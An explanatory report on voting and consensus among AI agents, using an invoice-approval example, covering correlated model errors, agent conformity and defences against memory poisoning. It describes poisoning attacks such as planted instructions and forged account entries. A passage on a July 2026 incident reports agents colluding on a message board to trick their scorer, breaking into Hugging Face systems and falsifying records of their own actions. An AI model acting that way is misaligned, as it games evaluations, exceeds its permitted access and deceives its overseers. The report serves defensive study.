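Suppose each agent misjudges 20% of difficult invoices. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least four of the seven are wrong is

P = Σ C(7, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁷⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.033, summed over k from 4 to 7,

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of seven. The majority is then wrong about 3.3% of the time. If all seven always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 20% of the time and six of the agents add nothing.

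Real agents probably fall somewhere between erring independently and all erring together. Suppose that in 30% of cases a shared cause, such as a habit of reasoning that all seven agents learned in training, makes them give the same answer, which is wrong 20% of the time. In the other 70% they err independently, and the majority is wrong 3.3% of the time. Overall, the majority is wrong in 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 3.3% = 8.3% of cases.

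| | Independent errors | Shared cause in 30% of cases | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than two agents wrong | 14.8% | 16.4% | 20% |
| Wrong majority (at least four) | 3.3% | 8.3% | 20% |
| Wrong quorum (at least five) | 0.5% | 6.3% | 20% |

If errors are independent, requiring five of the seven votes instead of four makes a wrong decision about seven times less likely. With the shared cause of error, the rate falls only from 8.3% to 6.3%, because whatever misleads five agents usually misleads all seven.

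An honest agent with a wrong answer isn't Byzantine, but its vote still counts towards a quorum. If wrong answers count as failures, f = 2 isn't credible for agents this error-prone, since more than two are wrong in about 15% of cases even when errors are independent. For agents that are wrong 5% of the time, the figure is 0.4% with independent errors and 1.8% with the shared cause. Shared causes therefore increase the risk proportionally more as the agents get better.

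Adding agents doesn't solve the problem. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as a group grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that a shared cause leaves each member more likely to be wrong than right. In the example this is 0.3 × 0.20 = 6%, so even a thousand agents would be wrong about 6% of the time. The same paper gives the number of independent voters that a group is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ).

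Here γ is the correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. In the example γ is 0.3, so the seven agents are worth 2.5 independent voters, and no group with this correlation is worth more than 3.3. This effective number of voters, n_eff, describes how much the vote share varies, so it is only a rough guide to how often the majority is wrong. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has an approximation that converts n_eff into a failure rate, but it gives 11.8% for the example instead of the exact 8.3%.

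All these figures apply when a shared cause of error arises by chance, but a fraudster can create one deliberately. If all seven agents run on the same model, the fraudster can try different invoices on another copy of it until it approves one. The agents' average error rate would be a poor predictor of their votes on that invoice.

### Programs written separately

Engineers faced the same question long before language models, because some safety systems run several versions of a program and take a vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the task with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After every program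 had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures were independent, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such tests. The shared failures involved students from both universities. For example, more than one programmer had forgotten that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

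At most eight of the 27 programs in the experiment failed on any test, so a vote among all 27 would have been right every time. Knight and Leveson stressed that their experiment doesn't show that voting is useless. Eight is also the largest number of Byzantine members, f, that a classical protocol tolerates in a group of 27. The failures were correlated but stayed within f because they were so rare. Some supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

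*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. It tested 69 combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of them produced a program that passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake again concerned geometry. Many programs calculated the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

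Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, about a third as many. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. But if the programs had failed independently at the same rates, voting would have cut the average more than a thousandfold, to less than one failure per group.

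A company could try to measure independence before relying on it, but this becomes impractical when joint failures must be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. An invoice group needs less reliability, so testing it on past invoices is more realistic.

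### Nine models, two votes

Language models that judge a text seem to share even more of their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen.

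The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. Seven models with the same correlation would be equivalent to 2.1. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

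In two similar tests, the best single model beat the majority by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy helped little. Such methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when they had access to the correct answers. Weighting answers by quality can improve a vote only so far, because it cannot add information that none of the voters has.

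Some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose, since Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed. But human disagreement explained at most about a third of the lost accuracy. By the same measure, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent voters. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o, are old, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models.

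Models also make correlated errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Three forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Some correlation is unavoidable because all forecasters get surprising events wrong, but the typical figure for human forecasters is only 0.1 to 0.3.

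### Mixing models and developers

The obvious remedy is to run the seven agents on models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some support for this. It found that errors were more strongly correlated between models with the same developer or basic architecture, but also between accurate models, so the benefit of mixing may shrink as models improve. Kohli reports that the study covered over 350 models and that, on some benchmarks, they agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time.

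The best evidence for mixing models comes from *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026). On a benchmark of formal logic problems, with groups of 2 to 16 agents, mixed groups beat uniform ones in nearly all settings. They also beat groups built on the best single model, so the gain didn't come simply from including a better model.

Other results are less encouraging. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested groups with a different model in each role on writing code, assessing job applicants and reviewing papers, and found that mixing models didn't bring the expected diversity. Making a single model's output more random didn't help either, because it changed the wording more than the conclusions. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 87 of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different coding tools (55%) failed on exactly the same tests.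 The share was only a little higher for pairs from the same tool (34 of 52, or 65%).

These results are compatible if mixing models improves accuracy but falls well short of independence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from earlier studies of code written by AI, one of which found less than half the improvement that independence would predict. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the prompt. The paper suggests that models from different companies fail alike because their developers train them on much of the same public text, sometimes build on the same earlier models, and evaluate them with the same tests.

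In Kohli's panel, the correlations ranged from 0.16 for the least similar pair of models to 0.60 for the most similar. A group of seven models would be equivalent to 3.6 independent voters if every pair had the lowest correlation, but only 1.5 if every pair had the highest. Choosing dissimilar models might therefore double a group's effective number of independent voters, though seven models that all differ this much may be hard to find.

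A developer's name is a poor guide to which models to choose. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends estimating how closely models are related from their behaviour and checking the estimate against actual failures. The invoice company could run candidate models on old invoices, including known forgeries, and record which invoices each model misjudges. It would have to repeat the test whenever a developer updated a model. Mixing models also makes an attack harder to prepare, since the fraudster needs an invoice that fools five different models, but it does not protect against a poisoned notebook that all seven agents read.

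### When agents follow a wrong majority

Agents whose errors are independent at first can lose that independence by talking to each other. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines conformity as giving the majority's view more weight than an agent's own evidence justifies. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) introduced an early benchmark for this behaviour in groups of language models.

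*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how agents' conformity changes when some of their peers support them. Each agent saw seven peers' answers. The table shows how often agents went along with the wrong answer, by model size.

| Peers on the agent's side | Up to 4 billion parameters | 7–14 billion | 27 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| One | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
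| Two | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| Three | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| Four | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

People tend to resist a wrong majority as soon as one other person does. The small and medium models kept conforming at about the same rate until their side was close to a majority. The large models conformed less with each additional agent that took their side, which suggests that frontier models may resist even better.

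Conformity can give a mistaken majority the extra votes it needs for a quorum. Suppose four invoice agents wrongly vote to pay and three vote to hold the payment. The quorum of five blocks the payment only if all three keep their votes, and each of them has two allies. If the rates in the table applied and the three decided separately, at least one would switch to the majority 58% of the time with the smallest models and 12% with the largest. This assumes that none of the four mistaken agents switches sides. Some might, but *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that wrong peers mislead a correct model more effectively than correct peers correct a mistaken one. Labelling a peer as an authority also made agents more likely to choose its answer, whether or not it was correct.

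*Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents that yield to a majority still represent their original premise internally. A vote taken after the discussion may therefore hide a disagreement that an earlier one would have revealed, so code should collect every vote before any agent sees how the others voted.

### Seven hundred agents and one attack

The largest known case of agents failing together happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Each agent was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 agent transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

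Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Some discovered that a software service they all used could carry messages, and on 8 July one of them started a message board. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, mainly to look for ways to trick the program that scored their work. Some sought private data at Hugging Face that might reveal how the scoring worked. On 11 July, after one agent had found a way into the company's systems and another had confirmed it, hundreds dropped other projects to join the attack. About 700 agents took part in total.

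When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them joined, though some took part only briefly. Agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators describe one agent that refused to take part and found none that tried to alert a human.

Most of the agents seem to have had the same motive. The investigators used a language model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer, 25 as doing work another agent had assigned them, and 21 as mentioning help for their peers (an agent could have several reasons). About 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The attackers mostly ran the same model,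 and they had the same kind of task and the same message board, so there was little reason to expect them to decide independently.

The agents adopted some of the safeguards that companies might use. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. Signatures could show who had sent an instruction, but the senders were still cheating. The agents also had informal rules for raising objections. One agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to data, another objected on ethical grounds, and the first dropped the idea. The objector seems to have been the agent that had found the way into Hugging Face.

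The investigators also found that some agents had falsified records of their own actions, in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they found were small tests, but they could not rule out having missed better-hidden ones. A company that wants to work out afterwards which agents misbehaved therefore has to keep its logs where the agents cannot change them.

### A third of which group?

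A classical protocol with 533 members could have tolerated at most 177 bad ones, but at least 480 of the 533 agents joined the attack. The protocol would have required 356 matching votes, so the attackers could have approved their own plan with over a hundred votes to spare. Changing the voting rules would not help when nine in ten members support the wrong side. Even among all 1,200 agents that ever used the board, the attackers made up 58%, far above the protocol's limit of just under a third.

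The 700 attackers were well under a tenth of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, so a vote among all the agents might have gone the other way. But nobody knows how the others would have behaved if they had found the board. The agents that did find it were often those with impossible tasks, which had the most to gain from cheating. A company could similarly make the mistake of assuming that the failure rate it measured for agents working alone will hold once they can talk to one another.

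The incident does not test consensus protocols as a defence, because OpenAI had not set one up. The agents never voted on whether to attack, and they had no common task that honest members were trying to protect. The incident also provides little evidence about groups that mix different models, since nearly all the attackers ran on one model, which OpenAI called "highly persistent" and did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally restrict GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking, and the investigators thought those filters would probably have blocked many of the attackers' actions. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and they warn that it made mistakes and sometimes adopted the attackers' point of view.

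There may have been a second message board. The website collusion.wiki has published about 18,000 posts from a public wiki where agents that said they were OpenAI's shared answers to a research task. The site's creators believe these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. They attribute the posts to OpenAI's agents based on network addresses and the names the agents chose, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have confirmed this. The posts appeared under more than 3,700 names, though the number of agents may be different. Several researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models in the July incident had been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May.

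The incident is a reason for the invoice company not to let the agents vote on everything. The rule that an employee must confirm any new account should hold even if all seven agents vote to pay. The agents can vote on questions where a shared mistake would do less harm, such as which invoices an employee should check first.

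## Can a vote among memories expose a false one?

A poisoned notebook can mislead all seven agents whichever models they run on, but a vote among the entries themselves might still help if it took place before any agent acted on them. If four notes about a supplier give one account number and a fifth gives another, software could set the fifth aside. This works only if most of the entries being compared are true.

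### How A-MemGuard compares memories

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a method of this kind in *A-MemGuard*, and several later studies have tested it. Checking entries one at a time can miss a harmful one, because a note such as "always prioritize urgent-looking emails" seems sensible until a phishing email arrives. A-MemGuard therefore judges each memory by the reasoning it leads to on the current task.

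1. Software retrieves four memories that resemble the current request.
2. The model responds to the request separately with each memory and reduces each response to a short chain of names and the relations between them.
3. A language model compares the four chains and marks any that don't fit with the request and the other chains.
4. The agent works only from the memories whose chains passed.
5. The rejected chains go into a second memory of "lessons". Before the agent acts, software searches the lessons for chains that resemble its plan. If it finds any, the agent must revise the plan.

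In one of the paper's examples, an agent answers a multiple-choice question about "societal security". One of its memories contains a planted instruction to shift the letter of its answer by four places whenever a question contains the word "security". Without the defence, the agent works out that the answer is B and then gives F. With the defence, the judging model rejects the planted memory because its chain is unrelated to the question's meaning. It also rejects a harmless memory about sovereignty, leaving two of the four memories.

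This is a "vote" only in a loose sense, because the judging model decides whether each chain is consistent and safe, and no code counts the chains on each side. Wei and colleagues also tried a mechanical rule that measured how far each chain lay from the average, but the attack still succeeded in at least 72% of their tests on health records.

### Attack reduction and the cost to normal work

The main tests used AgentPoison, the attack that writes false records directly into memory. One agent answered questions about health records and another answered general yes-or-no questions. The table gives the range across two models (GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model) and two retrieval methods.

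| | Health records | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds at retrieval, no defence | 100% | 20–38% |
| Attack succeeds at retrieval, A-MemGuard | 0–2% | 0–18% |
| Attack changes the final result, no defence | 100% | 28–54% |
| Attack changes the final result, A-MemGuard | 6–36% | 18–43% |
| Accuracy on ordinary tasks, no defence | 49–83% | 52–71% |
| Accuracy on ordinary tasks, A-MemGuard | 39–75% | 54–77% |

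The abstract of *A-MemGuard* claims that the method cuts attack success by over 95%. In these tests, the reduction was that large only at the retrieval stage for health records. Measured by the final result, it was 64% to 94% for health records and only 11% to 36% for general questions. The effect on ordinary work ranged from a gain of 14 percentage points to a loss of 12. The method also roughly doubled the text the models had to process.

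A-MemGuard reduced the average success rate of MINJA, the attack that needs only an ordinary user account, from 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 63% to 23% with Llama.

Comparing more memories helped a great deal. In one health-records test, the attack changed the final result 42% of the time when the agent retrieved two memories, 36% with four, 28% with six and 4% with eight. Sunil and colleagues found the opposite for an agent that didn't compare its memories. Extra memories seem to help only if the agent checks them against one another and most of them are true. Wei and colleagues explicitly assume that most are true.

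### Later tests of the same defence

The result depends on which model judges the memories. In *SAFE-Mem* (2026), A-MemGuard removed half of the successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Terra but less than a fifth of those on GPT-4o-mini. A defence was more necessary on GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, where attacks succeeded 50% of the time without one, compared with 27% on the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

False alarms are a bigger problem. *MAFIA* (2026) ran the official A-MemGuard code with GPT-5.4 mini on health records, retrieving four entries per question. The code flagged 72% to 81% of the false entries planted by the paper's own attack, but it also flagged 41% to 48% of the genuine ones. At those rates, an agent that retrieved one false entry and three genuine ones would lose more than one genuine entry on average. The paper concludes that this false-alarm rate is too high for A-MemGuard to be the only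 defence in that setting.

The method is also slow. *MIND* (2026) describes a lighter filter that ran 70% faster. All three papers promote either an attack or a rival defence, which gave the researchers some reason to look for settings where A-MemGuard does badly. The false alarms seem hard to dismiss, though, because they came from the official code.

### Memories that only state facts

Torres and colleagues object that A-MemGuard can't be applied to memories that store facts, because facts offer no reasoning paths to compare. Dash and colleagues distinguish between factual memory, records of past tasks, and reusable procedures. A record of how an agent handled an earlier task contains steps that software can compare with the steps in other records, while a fact such as "The supplier's account number ends in 4417" has no steps to compare.

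The objection is a little too strong, because A-MemGuard doesn't need to find reasoning in the memory. The model generates the reasoning by combining the memory with the current request. But when the memory only records a fact, the chain of reasoning will be very short. A true note leads to "supplier, has account, old number" and a false one to "supplier, has account, new number". Comparing these chains then amounts to little more than counting how many notes support each number.

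This also weakens the main evidence that Wei and colleagues give for why their method works. They extracted relations from harmless and malicious records in 17 kinds of task and found that fewer than 1% of the relations appeared in both. A planted instruction to shift letters would stand out, but a false account number would not, because it has the same relation as a true one and differs only in its value. The figure would also be more informative if compared with how often two harmless records share a relation, which might be rare too.

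A vote among entries would reject a true update as well as a forged one. When a supplier moves to another bank, the first note about the new account conflicts with every older note, just as a forged one would. For a payment, rejecting every change until someone has phoned the supplier is acceptable. But for delivery days or contact names, the vote would keep selecting outdated notes.

A vote also needs more than one memory. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of memory poisoning, adapted A-MemGuard to its own agents and had to skip the check whenever an agent retrieved a single record. For example, if a new supplier's only entry comes from a forged document, no other entry can contradict it.

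### How many false entries win the vote

Suppose the notebook has 100 entries, 10 of them false, and the software draws five at random and follows the majority. The false entries win if at least three of them are drawn:

P = [C(10, 3) × C(90, 2) + C(10, 4) × C(90, 1) + C(10, 5)] / C(100, 5) ≈ 0.0066.

That is about 0.7% for a notebook in which one entry in ten is false. The protection can be weaker than this suggests, because retrieval isn't random and an attacker can write entries that closely resemble the query.

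If a fraudster gets three notes into the notebook that closely match "which account does this supplier use?", those notes take three of the five retrieved places unless more than two genuine notes match better. When they do, the size of the notebook makes no difference. With 10,000 entries, a random draw of five would include all three false notes about once in 17 billion draws, whereas a similarity search would return them every time.

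The attacker doesn't need to know the exact query either. Torres and colleagues describe how an attacker could sort a public collection of emails by topic and word a false message to resemble likely user requests.

Dash and colleagues explain that repeating a false claim across several documents also makes an agent more likely to save it to memory, because agents summarising a long conversation tend to treat repetition as a sign of importance. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes FARMA, an attack that floods memory with consistent forged entries until they become the consensus. According to that paper, A-MemGuard works against attacks that add few entries but fails against FARMA.

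Such floods may leave other traces. Deshmukh and Das point out in *MemShield* that coordinated attacks show up in metadata, which content-only defences ignore. Three notes about one supplier's account, all from the same writer on the same afternoon, would look suspicious whatever their content.

### SMSR: random samples and a certificate

*SMSR* proposes a defence that brings back some of the protection of a random draw. It has two components.

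The first keeps out entries that didn't arrive through the approved route. A server adds a code to each entry, calculated from its text, session, time and a secret key. Someone who writes directly to the database can't produce a valid code, and the software ignores entries without one. In the tests, this reduced the success rate of such attacks from 93–100% to zero. The code doesn't stop a false account number that the reading agent copied from a document, because the server would sign that entry too.

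The second component deals with false entries that have valid codes. The software retrieves the 20 valid entries closest to the query, draws five of them at random, and has the model answer from those five. It does this five times. A second model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the most common label becomes the result.

The certificate is an upper limit on how often an attack can succeed. If t of the m shortlisted entries are false and each sample contains k entries, the probability that a sample contains no false entry is

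p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k).

With one false entry among 20, p is 0.75. The calculation assumes the worst, that a single false entry in a sample always produces a malicious answer. The attacker then needs false entries in at least three of the five samples, which happens with probability

δ = Σ C(5, i) × (1 − p)ⁱ × p⁵⁻ⁱ ≈ 0.104, summed over i from 3 to 5.

| False entries on a shortlist of 20 | Samples that contain one | Certified maximum | Shortlist needed for a maximum of 10% |
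|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10.4% | 21 |
| 2 | 45% | 40.2% | 39 |
| 3 | 60% | 68.4% | 57 |

With one false entry, the attack succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials, just under the limit. In a more realistic test, the agent itself wrote the false entry after a conversation with the attacker, and SMSR reduced the success rate from 65% to 5%. But with three false entries on a shortlist of 13, the attack still succeeded 93% of the time. Three false entries, enough to win a simple vote, therefore also defeat this defence unless the shortlist is much longer.

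### What the certificate assumes

The certificate holds only if the company can limit how many false entries reach the shortlist. To do this, *SMSR* suggests capping how much each user can write and rejecting near-duplicates. The paper also assumes that the secret key stays secret and that the judging model labels the answers correctly.

That last assumption is a large one, because each test question came with a known correct answer and a known malicious one. In normal use, the judging model isn't given the forged account number, and a company that already knew it wouldn't need a vote. The invoice company could avoid the problem by replacing the judging model with code that counts how often each account number appears in the five answers.

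Counting labels or numbers is also safer than counting identical sentences. Suppose two samples produce "The limit is $50,000" and the other three produce differently worded versions of "I don't know". A count of identical sentences gives the false answer two votes and each of the others one, so the false answer wins. In a trial with 15 questions, the attack succeeded 93% of the time when the software compared the exact wording of the answers and 13% when it compared labels for the same answers.

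The proof also seems to have a small gap. It assumes that a malicious answer needs three of the five labels to win, but two malicious labels, two correct ones and one "neither" would be a tie. A rule that never resolves a tie in favour of a malicious answer would close the gap, though it again relies on the labels being right.

A more basic limitation is that the random draw is as likely to pick a false entry as a true one. If only one genuine entry gives the supplier's account number, it appears in at least three of the five samples 10.4% of the time, the same as a single false entry. Most votes would then end without an account number. The tests count this as a success because they record a failure only when the final answer is malicious. The invoice group would correctly hold the payment, but the vote would not have shown which account is real.

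In testing, voting lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85% and took ten model calls per question instead of one. The accuracy figure seems to come from a store of only ten entries, so each sample contained half of them. With a shortlist of 57, a sample of five would miss a particular entry 91% of the time, so accuracy could fall much further.

*SMSR* also compares its defence with one in the style of A-MemGuard, which let through 3.8% of attacks, while *SMSR*'s let through 8.0%. This result provides little evidence about voting among memories, because the A-MemGuard-style defence answered once with the retrieved memories and once without any, and used the second answer when the two differed.

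### Entries that do harm together or later

Both defences work best when a false entry is harmful by itself. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,227 test cases at three levels to examine what happens when the entry is harmless on its own.

At the first level, one entry contains the whole attack, such as a note that a company's software now runs at a new address, which belongs to the attacker. At the second, the attacker spreads the attack over several entries. The attacker records in one entry that there are two environments for running the software, in another that the new one is faster, and in a third its address. At the third level, an entry has no effect until a particular task comes up. The entry might be an instruction to send a hidden copy of the month-end financial report to an outside address.

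The table shows how often the agents gave the attacker's answer, averaged over ten models.

| Defence | One harmful entry | Several entries combined | One entry with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Consistency check before storage | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Language model judges each entry before storage | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Retrieval that favours reliable sources | 44% | 17% | 72% |
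| Consistency check, source weighting and anomaly filter together | 4% | 12% | 14% |

The consistency check blocked nearly all of the simplest attacks but let through about a quarter of the others. The combined defence did best at every level and reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks by less than one percentage point. False entries from tools or other agents did more damage than those from users, which is a concern for groups of agents that share a memory.

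Gao and colleagues don't seem to have tested A-MemGuard or SMSR, so these results only suggest how well a vote at retrieval would work. A-MemGuard is weak against attacks spread over several entries because it builds each chain from one memory, so its comparison may never include the harmful combination. SMSR gives the model a random sample of five entries together, which could separate the fragments of an attack. If three fragments were on a shortlist of 20, all three would appear in the same sample less than 1% of the time.

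Voting at retrieval may work better against dormant entries than the table suggests. A check before storage takes place while the entry still looks harmless. A-MemGuard compares memories when the month-end report is due, and an instruction to copy in an outsider would probably stand out then if the agent had enough other memories of how it normally sends such reports.

### Voting among entries and voting among copies

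"Consensus" can also refer to a vote in which several agents or machines compare their separate copies of the same notebook, as in Castro and Liskov's protocol. This kind of vote detects different kinds of corruption from a vote among memories.

| Corruption | Vote among entries in one notebook | Vote among seven copies of the notebook |
|---|---|---|
| One false entry that contradicts several true ones | Often catches it | Misses it, because every copy contains the entry |
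| Three false entries that closely match the query | Usually misses them | Misses them |
| Someone changes the account number in two copies after it was stored | May miss it, especially if no other entry gives the number | Catches it, because five copies still agree |
| An agent sends different versions of one entry to different copies | Misses it if each version looks plausible | Catches it while at most two of the seven are Byzantine |
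| The only entry about a supplier is false | Misses it | Misses it |

A vote among copies of the notebook checks only whether it still contains what someone wrote. A vote among its entries can sometimes detect a false claim, but a fraudster can obtain votes much more easily. The fraudster would have to take over three agents or machines to gain three votes among the copies, but may only have to send three documents that the reading agent finds worth noting to gain three among the entries. This is a form of Douceur's Sybil attack in which one attacker supplies many entries instead of many identities.

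In a third arrangement, each agent would build its own notebook from its own sources. If the reading agent learned the false account from a forged document while two others had learned the old account from confirmed payments, a vote among the three could expose the error. The vote wouldn't help if all three had read the same forgery, because their errors would be correlated and they would no longer count as three independent votes.

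Software could use provenance to make votes harder to obtain by counting one vote for each original source. Three notes copied from one forged document would then count once. The fraudster could still send three documents under different names, so the company would have to decide which sources to count. For bank accounts, its rule about phoning the supplier already does this, and a vote among older notes would add little. Voting could be more useful for knowledge that has no official source, such as which colleague can usually find a missing delivery number, because several agents may have relevant experience and a wrong answer wastes only some time.
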